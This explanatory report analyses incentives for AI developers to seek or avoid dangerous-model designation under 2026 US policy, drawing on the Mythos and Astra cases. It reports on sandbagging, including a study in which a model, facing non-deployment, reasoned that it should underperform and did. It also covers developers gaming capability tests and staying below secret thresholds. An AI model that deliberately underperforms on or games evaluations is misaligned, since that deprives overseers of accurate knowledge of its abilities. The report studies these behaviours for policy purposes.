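# Why AI developers seek or avoid having a model designated dangerous

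## What designation is and when a developer wants it

In artificial intelligence (AI) governance, designation is the formal classification of a model or company as dangerous enough for special treatment. A government agency can apply the label, and so can the company that built the model, under its own safety policy. The classification usually rests on a dangerous capability, meaning an ability that could cause severe harm if misused or uncontrolled. One example is helping to make a biological weapon. Another, at issue in the best-known cases of 2026, is finding unknown software flaws and writing programs that exploit them.

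Developers that year both publicised and resisted the idea that their models were dangerous. In April Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* said that the company's new model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to a program's makers) and opened the model only to selected organisations. Two months later the US government used export controls to cut off access to two successor models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the flaws in the government's demonstration as minor, simple and within reach of other public models. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, took the two positions in the opposite order. In June its chief executive, Sam Altman, began a post with "Bad news" and said that the government had asked for a limited preview of GPT-5.6 instead of an open launch, according to the Center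 for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. In September OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) introduced the next model, GPT-6 Astra, as the most capable it had ever broadly deployed, and in the next sentence as its first to reach the level of cyber capability that OpenAI calls Critical.

Neither company flatly contradicted itself. A model can be dangerous without safeguards and acceptable with them, as Anthropic argued about Fable 5, one of the two models that the government cut off. Still, both companies emphasized the danger when they controlled the terms of release and objected when the government set them. A simple explanation is that a developer wants the label when it benefits from it.

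### Thresholds, tests and the people who apply them

A threshold is the level at which designation applies. Some thresholds count training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. California's law SB 53 sets its threshold at 10^26 operations. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, pointed out in August 2026 that a threshold that is too broad burdens harmless models, while one that is too narrow misses risky ones. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) warns that ambiguities in how to count compute create loopholes. Other thresholds describe an ability. A model meets OpenAI's Critical threshold if it can find and exploit zero-day flaws in many well-defended, critical systems with no human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets when given only a broad goal. A threshold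 can also apply to a company. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that the law should cover large developers rather than particular models.

A threshold based on ability needs a test, and the result depends on elicitation, the effort the tester puts into getting a model to show everything it can do. It includes the tools the model may use, the wording of the prompts, any extra training and the number of attempts. Suppose a model has a one-in-ten chance of breaking into a target on each try. A tester who allows one try will probably record a failure, but a tester who allows the same model twenty independent tries has about an 88 percent chance of seeing at least one success.

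In self-referral, a developer tells the deciding authority that its model may meet the criteria. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Executive Order 14409, June 2026) lets developers do this by asking the government whether a model still under development counts as a "covered frontier model", the order's label for models with advanced cyber capabilities.

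Any such regime has to specify who measures, who decides and who bears the consequences. Under the executive order, government agencies run a classified set of tests, the director of the National Security Agency decides after consulting other officials, and the developer bears the delay. Under OpenAI's own policy, the company measures, decides and pays for the safeguards, while the public bears the risk that the company is wrong. The Michael Dukakis Institute objected in September 2026 that OpenAI had set the Critical threshold, created the scale and done the assessment itself, though the institute granted that the company had disclosed unusually well, including facts against its own interest. Putting a government in charge reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because the developer still works with the model before any official sees it and, under a voluntary scheme, chooses whether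 to bring it to the government.

### What the label costs and what it brings

Delay is the most visible burden. The executive order gives the government up to 30 days with a covered model before the developer releases it to other trusted partners, and Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) advised developers to consider allowing for that period in their release schedules. Companies have also imposed longer delays on themselves. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company held Mythos back for four months, according to Constantin's *“I take responsibility”: Amodei defends Anthropic’s race to the top* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) put the gap between the restricted announcement and a public version at under three months. Either delay is long in a market where rivals release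 new models several times a year.

Designation can also bring expensive security measures. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" from the new standards, including a two-week pause in one kind of training and a hold on the company's largest planned run. Monitoring added roughly 20 percent to the computing power used to run the monitored models. OpenAI attributed these measures to both early evidence that Astra might be Critical and a security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face. After such an incident, a developer would have faced some of this expense and delay even without the prospect of designation.

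A developer also loses customers when its model is designated dangerous. Amodei said that Anthropic had turned away firms under Chinese control. The company kept customer data for 30 days to catch people misusing Fable 5, and said this policy hurt it with customers. Many users complained that the model's safeguards blocked too much. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) warned that extra checks would sometimes stop legitimate work, even work with no obvious link to cybersecurity.

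Designation's effect on liability is harder to estimate. A court deciding whether a company was careless will ask what the company knew, and a formal designation is written proof that it knew of the danger. But hidden test results can look worse in court than a designation the company accepted and acted on, so fear of lawsuits does not always give a company reason to hide the danger.

Prestige is the benefit that outsiders mention most. Customers see a "Critical" rating as evidence that the model is very good at something difficult, and so do investors and the engineers whom every AI company is trying to recruit. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) described OpenAI's restricted launch as an echo of Anthropic's and the company as trying to regain the initiative.

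People disagree about how much weight this motive deserves. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) rejected the cynical versions, in which companies warn of catastrophe to advertise their products, to distract from present harms or to have the state shut out competitors. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, more than half saw at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or something comparably severe. Amodei was discussing the danger in 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. This is strong evidence that the companies did not invent the risk to sell software. It has less bearing on smaller choices, such as which test result to put first in a press release, because a developer who sincerely believes in the danger still gains from a striking number.

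A restricted release lets a developer pick its first customers and present the restriction as a privilege. Anthropic's launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and more than 40 other organisations also received access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations as part of the arrangement. After the free credits, participants paid $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) fed into the model and $125 per million it produced. A developer can also win government business. The executive order directs agencies to help federal bodies, states, cities and operators such as rural hospitals and community banks obtain cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. The developer also helps the government choose which trusted partners get early access.

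The last benefit is a barrier to smaller rivals. A security team and an isolated computing environment cost much the same whether a company has a thousand customers or a hundred million, so a large developer can afford requirements that would put a small one out of business. Legislators can reduce this advantage by applying the strictest rules only to large companies, as California does with frontier developers that have at least $500 million in revenue.

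### The net value of designation

The net value of designation, v, is the benefits that the label brings the developer minus the burdens. v includes only differences that the label itself makes. If a company would have built the secure environment anyway, the cost of building it is not included.

For example, a developer that expects $40 million in benefits from a designation and $100 million in burdens has a net value, v, of minus $60 million, so it would prefer not to be designated. A competitor with the same burdens but $160 million in benefits has a v of plus $60 million, so it would want the designation.

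Real developers differ in this way for several reasons. Size matters because fixed costs weigh more heavily on smaller developers. The customer base matters too. A company that sells security tools to banks loses little from a restricted release, but one with a mass-market chatbot loses a great deal. A developer that publishes its models for anyone to download may be unable to comply without abandoning its business. The order in which developers cross a threshold also matters, because the first gets most of the publicity and later ones get mainly paperwork.

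Relations with the government can change the sign of v. Proof of a powerful cyber capability may help a company on good terms with the government win a contract, but it may give the government a pretext to further restrict a company on bad terms with it. The Center for American Progress described a months-long legal fight in which the Defense Department tried to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk", while OpenAI signed a contract to provide AI on the department's classified systems. Semafor reported that the Pentagon affirmed its ban on Mythos on the same day that OpenAI began rolling out Astra.

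### When honesty pays

A developer has a reason to hide its model's danger only when the model is above the threshold and v is negative. It has a reason to exaggerate the danger only when the model is below the threshold and v is positive. In all other cases, the developer wants the authority to believe the truth.

Take the hider first, and write |v| for the size of its loss from designation. If it reports, it loses |v| for certain. If it hides, the authority catches it with probability p. The developer then gets the label anyway, loses |v|, and pays a fine F as well. The expected loss from hiding is therefore p × (|v| + F), and reporting is at least as good when |v| is no larger than that. Subtract p|v| from both sides. What remains on the left is |v|(1 − p), the loss that the developer can expect to dodge. On the right is pF, the fine that it can expect to pay. Dividing by p gives the condition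 for honesty:

**F ≥ |v|(1 − p)/p**

Suppose |v| is $60 million and p is 0.2. Hiding succeeds four times in five, so it is worth $48 million on average. The fine F is imposed only one time in five, so it must be five times that amount, or $240 million, to cancel the gain.

The exaggerator's sum is similar. If it tells the truth it gets no label and gains nothing. If it exaggerates, it enjoys v whenever the authority fails to catch it, which happens with probability 1 − q. With probability q the authority does catch it, withdraws the label and imposes a fine G. The expected gain is (1 − q)v − qG, and honesty is at least as good when that figure is zero or less:

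**G ≥ v(1 − q)/q**

With v at $60 million and q at 0.5, exaggeration brings in $30 million on average before any fine. If the developer is fined half the time, the fine must be at least $60 million to offset that gain.

The model omits some factors, most of which make honesty harder to secure. If an authority catches a dishonest developer only after a year of unrestricted sales, it cannot undo those sales, so the fine has to be larger than the formula suggests. A young company may not have $240 million to lose. Where the threshold is classified, as in the United States, a developer may not know whether its AI model is above or below it.

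The executive order sets no fine. With F at zero, the first condition fails for any developer with a negative v unless detection is certain. As written, the US scheme should therefore attract the developers that want the label and miss those that do not. The Center for American Progress argued that the export controls on Anthropic act as an implicit threat to every other developer, which would amount to an unwritten F of unknown size.

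### Why scoring low is easier than scoring high

In the example, the authority has a better chance of catching exaggeration than concealment because anybody can do badly on a test by trying less, but it is difficult to score above one's ability on a sealed test. A sealed test is one whose questions neither the developer nor the model has seen.

*Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) presents a formal model of testing for dangerous capabilities. It ranks tests by the severity of the danger each can detect, and estimates how dangerous a system is from the most severe danger that any test finds. The model assumes that tests never detect a danger beyond the system's true level, so the results give only a lower bound on how dangerous the system is. This assumption suits cyber tests, where an attack program either works or does not, but it suits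 multiple-choice exams less well because a system can pass by lucky guessing.

Their formula implies that concealment is safest when a model is barely over the threshold. The chance that testers notice a crossed threshold depends on how sensitive the tests are between the threshold and the model's true level. If that sensitivity is a constant r, and the model is a distance d above the threshold, the chance of detection is 1 − e^(−rd). If the authority tests every model and treats each crossing it finds as proof of hiding, this chance can replace p in the first honesty condition, which becomes F ≥ |v|/(e^(rd) − 1). For a developer with $60 million at stake, the necessary fine is about $35 million when rd is 1, about $240 million when rd is 0.22, and nearly $1.2 billion when rd is 0.05. No realistic fine would therefore deter a developer from hiding a model barely over the threshold. Bova and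 colleagues add that competition between AI companies can prevent good tests from being developed, or stop anyone from acting on the results, and either effect lowers p further.

A developer can easily get a low score from a capable model. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) summarises an experiment in which researchers measured models on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge, and then told them in the prompt what accuracy to hit. Models that were better at following instructions and reasoning were also more prone to hide what they knew. Even without such a prompt, a developer can withhold a tool, stop after a few attempts or test the version with the safeguards switched on, and then describe each choice as standard procedure. One model can also have several honest scores. OpenAI, for example, noted that its published cyber results for Astra came from a special access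 tier rather than the default product.

A developer that wants to inflate a model's results has to get round the sealed test, and it usually does so in one of three ways. The first is to run many tests and announce only the best results. The second is to use leaked test items, which let a model remember answers that it appears to work out. OpenAI worried that its model Astra had seen test material in training when it scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. The company built a new set from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, and Astra still far outperformed its predecessor. That was a sound precaution, though OpenAI both wrote and marked the new test. The third is to stage a demonstration, in which the developer picks the target and decides how much human help to mention. Cyber claims are especially hard for outsiders to check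 because nobody can responsibly publish a flaw before the software's owner has fixed it.

An authority with a sealed test can defeat all of these by asking the model to repeat the result. This is why q can be higher than p, but only if someone runs the test. When a company designates its own model, no outsider has to confirm the result, and q may be close to zero. At q = 0.05, it would take a fine of $1.14 billion to deter the exaggerator with $60 million at stake. This report later covers rules that could raise these probabilities or bring v closer to zero.

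### When the model holds back

So far in this report, "sandbagging" has meant a developer making a model appear less capable than it is. Much of the technical literature uses the word for a model's own behaviour. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) defines it as a model concealing its true capabilities, and adds that bad actors may deliberately train models to defeat dangerous-capability tests. In that case the model underperforms because its developer intends to deceive.

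The evidence that models underperform on purpose without being told to is weaker than the level of concern would suggest. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) describes two early experiments. In one, a model followed researchers' instructions to give wrong answers whenever a right one might provide dangerous information. In the other, researchers gave a model the goal of advancing mathematics and told it that it would not be deployed if it got more than half the answers right. It scored lower than it did without the warning, and wrote in its reasoning that it needed to underperform. The second result is more interesting because nobody told the model to fail, but the researchers had still supplied both the goal and the threat. *Propensities Please* (2026) uses a similar setup with a tighter control. Its test presents harmless questions as a stand-in for a dangerous-capability test and includes only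 those that the same model has already answered correctly under plain conditions, so a wrong answer is hard to attribute to ignorance.

Outside such experiments, nobody knows a model's true score. *Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem* (2025) proposes a statistical test that tries to tell deliberate failure from real inability using only the sequence of results. Improvement over time is also hard to interpret. *Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI* (Kumarage, Bauer and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models for a range of behaviours, including deception and gaming evaluations, and detected risky conduct at rates from about 14 to 73 percent. Newer generations did much better, which may mean that they behave better or that they are better at recognising a test.

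In the honesty conditions, a fine works differently when the model, rather than the developer, is holding back. The threat of F gives a developer a reason to report what it knows. If the model has fooled the developer too, the developer has nothing to confess, and a fine helps only by making it search harder before it reports a low score. A developer with a negative v has little wish to search. It also has a ready excuse if the authority later gets a higher score from the same model, because an outsider who sees only the two scores cannot easily tell whether the developer or the model was holding back.

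## The US "covered frontier model" label and government contracts

Executive Order 14409, which President Donald Trump signed on 2 June 2026, sets up a voluntary review for AI developers. OpenAI and Anthropic both praised the order, partly because they expected to help write the details, but probably more because they want to keep the US government as a customer.

### What the order sets up

Section 3 of the White House order gave officials from the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to develop the classified benchmark and set the threshold that the NSA director applies. The benchmark is a set of cyber tests.

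The same officials had to design the voluntary framework through which developers refer their models, give the government early access and help choose the trusted partners. The government's 30 days end when the partners get access, rather than at public release. The order sets no limit on how long the partners may have the model to themselves, so a developer could wait well over a month before a general launch.

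Section 3(c) adds that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for new models. In *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer* (2026), Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar at George Washington University, explains where this clause came from. She writes that the White House invited technology executives to a signing ceremony but cancelled it hours beforehand, reportedly after phone calls from the former White House AI adviser David Sacks and other industry leaders. Opponents said that the review would slow American companies in the race with China, and some feared that it would turn into licensing. Twelve days later Trump signed a version that kept the clause and cut the government's access window from 90 days to 30.

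Shortening the waiting period could change whether a developer wants the label. Suppose the label brings a developer $40 million in benefits and each day of waiting costs it $1 million. The net value of designation, v, is then minus $50 million with a 90-day wait and plus $10 million with a 30-day wait, for the same model.

The label creates no duties by itself. Tillipman points out that the NSA director can designate a model without a request from its developer, so not asking for the label does not guarantee avoiding it. But the early access, the waiting period and the choice of partners are all part of the voluntary framework, so a developer that receives the label can decline to take part without breaking any rule in the order. A developer that thinks the label is wrong has no right under the order that a court could enforce, and officials share their assessments only "as appropriate".

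The order also moved the decision away from the civilians who had been doing similar work. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the Commerce Department, and its predecessor had tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic under public agreements since 2024. Google, Microsoft and xAI joined in May 2026. By then, CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments. SiliconANGLE's *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI wanted CAISI to keep the lead. Instead, officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while the government put the order into effect, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which cites the Wall Street Journal. Outsiders could compare those reports with a developer's own claims. Without them, only officials with security clearances can tell whether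 the government's test results support a company's boasts about its model's cyber skills.

### The unpublished framework

The White House said it had finished the framework by its 1 August deadline, and officials briefed companies on it three days later. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*. The administration has not published the framework, so outsiders know about it only from people who attended the briefings.

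A covered frontier model is reportedly one that is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and presents national security risks. Axios' *Scoop* reported that the framework does not clearly define "state of the art" or "national security risk". In September, a source told Axios for another *Scoop* (2026) that the definition amounted to the government telling the industry "you know what I mean".

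This description does not fit the order well. Section 3 covers AI models in general and ties the label to cyber capabilities, with no exception for any form of release. "State of the art" is also a standard that changes over time. A model that leads the field in August may be ordinary by December, even though it can still break into the same systems. A company a few months behind the leader might therefore never have a model that qualifies. To judge whether its model is state of the art at launch, a developer would also have to guess what its rivals are about to release.

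Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible. The government then tests something near the finished product, so a developer cannot get a low score by sending in a half-trained version. But the developer learns the result when its launch plans are nearly complete and delay hurts most. A review just before launch also does little about the months in which companies use unreleased models internally. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, notes that critics of earlier proposals had worried about this internal use.

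The framework also limits employees' access to a model during the 30 days and requires secure storage and detailed access logs. Nolan takes these employees to be the developer's staff. If that is right, a company could lose a month's use of its best model during the review. But the order lists protection against insider risk as a condition of the government's access, so the restriction may instead apply to government employees and protect the developer's secrets.

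Axios' sources say many companies with less advanced systems will probably fall outside the framework. Nolan reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia were among the companies at the August meeting, and that the companies there agreed to the arrangement. *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (Hale, 2026) describes how White House officials had already urged Meta in June to submit models for review, as OpenAI, Google and others were doing.

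It is much less clear whom the scheme has designated. The NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said in August that the agency wanted access to "all the models", but he named no participating company and did not disclose whether anyone had supplied an unreleased system, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026). The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, and Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that the public did not know which models it covered.

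### A risk label and a credential

Tillipman distinguishes the designation from participation in the evaluation. The designation is a warning that a model has crossed a dangerous threshold, not a certification that the model is safe or good. But taking part in the evaluation gives a developer a credential, because it can tell buyers that its model has been through the government's process.

She reasons that most people who buy software for federal agencies cannot test a frontier model's cyber capabilities themselves, because they lack the experts, the test environments and the classified information about threats. No official wants to have chosen a model that later causes a serious incident. Both buyer and seller can cite a central evaluation, so buyers will tend to prefer models that have gone through one, even if nobody tells them to.

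Tillipman describes three ways this preference could become a requirement. One is for Congress to write the requirement into a statute, as it did in Section 508 of the Rehabilitation Act, which requires agencies to buy technology that is accessible to disabled users. Suppliers had to document that their products complied, and other large buyers began asking for the same documents. Many suppliers found it cheaper to make one accessible product than two versions.

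The executive branch could also act through procurement policy, without a new law. A president issues an order, the White House budget office turns it into guidance, and agencies put the guidance into their contracts. The government implemented an earlier order against "woke AI" this way. The Energy Department now has a contract clause that treats compliance with the resulting principles as material to winning a contract and being paid, and the clause binds subcontractors at every level. A national security memorandum issued within days of Executive Order 14409 goes further by directing defence and intelligence agencies to end contracts, where the law allows, with companies that show a pattern of conduct inconsistent with the memorandum's AI policies.

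The third route is through individual contracts. An agency can ask bidders whether they take part in the frontier-model process, or a large contractor can protect itself by requiring its suppliers to participate. This can put pressure on an AI developer that has never signed a government contract but whose customers have.

A requirement of this kind can work as a floor or as what Tillipman calls a discriminator. A floor is pass or fail, so a company that does not take part cannot win. A discriminator gives participants an advantage in scoring. Suppose an agency marks bids out of 100 and gives 10 of those points for participation. A participant with 80 points for everything else scores 90 and beats a non-participant with 85. The non-participant loses the contract because it stayed out, even though joining was voluntary. Tillipman expects scoring advantages to come first and some of them to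 become floors later.

Her precedents support the general pattern. FedRAMP, the government's security programme for cloud services, began as guidance, became in practice a condition of selling to agencies, and was later written into law. Cybersecurity rules for defence contractors grew out of a 2010 executive order, but industry resistance narrowed them and delayed their introduction for years. That pace is slow for AI, where a model may be out of date before an agency has finished rewriting its standard clauses. Individual contracts are the quickest of the three routes.

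The framework, finished after Tillipman wrote, makes it less likely that agencies will buy only models that have been through the process. That policy would exclude every open model and probably most small developers, since neither can readily take part, and an administration that promotes American open models would have trouble defending it. A scoring advantage for models that have been through the process would be easier to defend and would give the large closed developers most of the same benefit.

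Courts could also add pressure to participate. The law firm Ropes & Gray warns that voluntary frameworks with broad participation tend to become the accepted standard of care. If so, a developer that stayed out could have to defend that decision in court after an accident.

### What refusing the Pentagon cost Anthropic

Before Trump signed the order, AI developers had seen what a dispute with the government could lead to. Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The contract prohibited using Anthropic's Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, directed his department to add language allowing "any lawful use" to its AI contracts.

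Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) bases its account of what happened next on a later court opinion. Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave Anthropic three days to accept the new terms. Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems was a significant supply chain risk, and three days later the department ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. The designation also stops defence contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon.

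This designation treats the supplier as a threat to the government's own systems, so probably no company would want it. Unlike the covered frontier model label, it does not depend on how well a model can attack computers.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two legal powers, and the courts disagreed. In August a federal judge in California found one designation to be "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation, made under a 2018 law on the security of government purchasing. The majority said the Pentagon reasonably feared that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it doing work the Pentagon considered authorised and necessary (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label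 Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. In its petition, Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of hostility or bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree to the rehearing. Morse based this prediction on three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive.

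The Pentagon has a reasonable concern, since an army cannot depend on software that its supplier might switch off or weaken. But the penalty went far beyond the loss of one contract, and it fell on a company that had openly refused a term, not deceived its customer. The government also applied it unevenly. Defense One, citing the New York Times, reported that the NSA had negotiated exceptions with Anthropic and was using versions of Mythos experimentally to test the defences of US military networks. The cyber skill that makes a model dangerous also makes agencies reluctant to give the model up, which gives developers another reason to want officials to know about that skill.

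The threat of losing government business therefore gives developers a strong reason to join the voluntary framework. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* cites a person familiar with the discussions who said that the framework relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces". The pressure increased in June, when the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's models, and again two weeks later, when OpenAI limited its release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. But developers can take part without being honest. A developer can attend every meeting and submit every model while putting little effort into elicitation, and this will harm its relations with the government only if somebody notices.

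### Referring a model against a secret threshold

Keeping the threshold secret makes it harder for a developer to stay just below it. Suppose a developer scores its models on its own 100-point cyber test. If it knows that the government's threshold is equivalent to a score of 70, it can hold a model at 69 and be sure to avoid the label. If it knows only that the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 60 and 80, a model at 69 has a 45 percent chance of being above it. To be sure of avoiding the label, the developer would have to stop at 60 and give up nine points of ability that customers might pay for.

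The same uncertainty makes it harder for developers to refer their own models honestly. Even if Congress made referral compulsory, a company that failed to report a model at 69 could plausibly say it did not know the model qualified. A regulator might then have to fine companies only in obvious cases, or require developers to report every model above some lower, public threshold.

Uncertainty also affects which developers ask for a determination. Suppose asking costs $5 million in staff time and exposed secrets. A developer that values the label at $60 million should ask whenever it sees more than a one-in-twelve chance of getting it. On the scale above, it would submit a model that scores only 62. This is not dishonest, because the developer does not know whether the model qualifies, but it may fill the NSA's queue with models that are probably harmless.

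Suppose the NSA designates only models that developers submit, and the label would cost one developer $60 million. Without a credential for taking part, this developer never submits a model. Now suppose the credential is worth $40 million in better chances at government contracts, whatever the NSA decides. After the $5 million cost of submitting, the developer gains $35 million before any loss from the label, so it submits a model only if it thinks the chance of designation is below about 58 percent. It will submit a model that scores 70 but withhold one that scores 75. A moderate credential therefore brings in doubtful cases but misses the models most likely to be dangerous. To attract a developer that is certain its model qualifies for the label, the credential would have to be worth more than $65 million.

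The threshold also becomes less secret to companies that take part often. From each yes or no, a developer learns which side of the threshold its model is on. If each model's score happened to halve the remaining range, three answers could narrow a 20-point range to 2.5 points. Real scores won't fall so neatly, and the NSA can move the threshold, but a regular participant will still learn more than a newcomer. After a few rounds, it may be able to keep its models just below the threshold, which the secrecy was supposed to prevent.

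### Open weights as a way out

The framework excludes open-weight models, whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download and modify, and states that nothing in it restricts them after release. A developer that dislikes the label can therefore avoid the review legally, and without hiding anything, by publishing the model's weights.

The exemption looks backwards from a safety point of view. A company that offers a model through its own service can watch for misuse, improve the safeguards or withdraw the model. Once it publishes the weights, it can't do any of this for copies that other people hold, and those people can remove the safeguards. If review before release is useful at all, it should be most useful for models whose weights will be published, because that release can't be reversed.

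The exemption also depends on whether the developer plans to release the weights. Before launch, outsiders cannot tell an open-weight model from a closed one, because only the company has the weights in either case. Someone has to classify the model before the review would begin, and the obvious evidence is the developer's word. The public accounts of the framework do not explain what happens if a company promises an open release and then changes its mind.

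One reason for the exemption is that the administration wants American open models to spread around the world, as Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026) reported, and a month's review would slow them down. A voluntary scheme also could not bind the Chinese companies behind many of the strongest open models. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy told Axios that the framework was never the right tool for them. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Axios that the administration seemed to fear a closed AI oligopoly more than competition from Chinese models.

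Some open-weight developers worry that their exemption will lead customers to choose closed models that seem to have government approval, according to Nolan. Other observers think the exemption helps companies that are trying to catch up, since they face fewer obligations. Both views make sense if v differs between companies. Avoiding the review benefits a developer that wants to reach as many users as possible, but a developer that hopes to sell an open model to banks or federal agencies loses a credential that its closed competitors can get.

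Few companies that sell access to closed models would publish the weights to avoid a 30-day review, because they would be giving away their product. The exemption for open-weight models matters more to developers that are undecided about publishing weights, and to those that already publish them and would otherwise have had to change their practice. The exemption may not last, as officials told companies at the August meeting that they were considering adding open-weight models later, according to Mitchell (2026) in *SCOOP*.

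### Should the rules be secret?

The administration has said little in public about why it is keeping the framework private. A White House official told Axios that being unclassified did not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Mitchell reports two defences, national security and the fact that the document is still changing. Tillipman also accepts a practical reason for keeping the benchmark secret. If the NSA published its test tasks, attack methods and marking scheme, developers could train their models on the answers, and hostile governments would learn what American officials consider most dangerous.

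That argument is strong for the test questions but weaker for the threshold, where secrecy prevents some evasion but makes honest referral harder. It barely applies to the procedure. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, said that there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark but none to hide how the programme works. The framework is still changing, but that is not much of an obstacle to publishing it, since a government can release a dated version and replace it later.

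People who disagree about how much regulation AI needs have all objected to the framework's secrecy. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime" made behind closed doors. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants enforceable federal rules, objected that a rulebook for protecting the public does not work if only technology companies know what is in it. In September, that group and the Center for Democracy and Technology led a letter from 28 organisations asking the White House to publish the framework, as *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) first reported. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation filed a freedom of information request, arguing that final agency decisions of this kind are public records.

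*A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) argues that secrecy also helps the companies that officials invited, noting that the August preview largely left out smaller and open-source developers. Invited companies can plan their launches around the review and ask officials what unclear phrases mean, while other companies have to decide whether to join without knowing the terms. The advantage is limited because small developers that fall outside the framework avoid the delay, and the invited companies could not scan or photograph the document and have had to rely on memory.

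The strongest reason to publish the procedure is that self-referral cannot work without it. The government could say which office receives a model, what a developer must hand over and how long each stage takes without revealing any test questions. In September, sources told Axios that companies still did not even know how to engage the government.

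## Anthropic's announcement of Mythos and the export controls that followed

On 12 June 2026, ten days after Trump signed the executive order, the Commerce Department used export control law to restrict two Anthropic models. It did not go through the order's voluntary process, which officials were still designing. Anthropic had spent the previous two months warning the public and the government about this family of models.

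### The April announcement and what outsiders found

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April, writing that AI models could now surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software flaws. Mythos Preview had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. It had found another in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tools had run five million times without detecting the flaw. It had also combined several flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the software on most of the world's servers, to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control.

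The maintainers had already fixed these flaws, so other people could check them. For many unfixed flaws, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a document. Once Anthropic releases the document, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the company had the details in April. But a hash doesn't show how serious a flaw is, so at first readers had to take Anthropic's word for most of the thousands it announced.

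The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own tests of the model. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports a 73 percent success rate on expert-level tasks that no model could complete before April 2025. AISI also tested the model on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say whether it would succeed against a well-defended target. AISI found that a later version of Mythos Preview finished the attack in 6 of 10 attempts, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished it in 3.

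Anthropic had claimed a leap both in finding software flaws and in writing programs that exploit them. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) looks at the two skills separately. It combines about 15 cyber benchmarks into one index, which puts Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval of three to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 about three months ahead. Most of these benchmarks measure exploitation, so the index is good evidence only for that part of Anthropic's claim.

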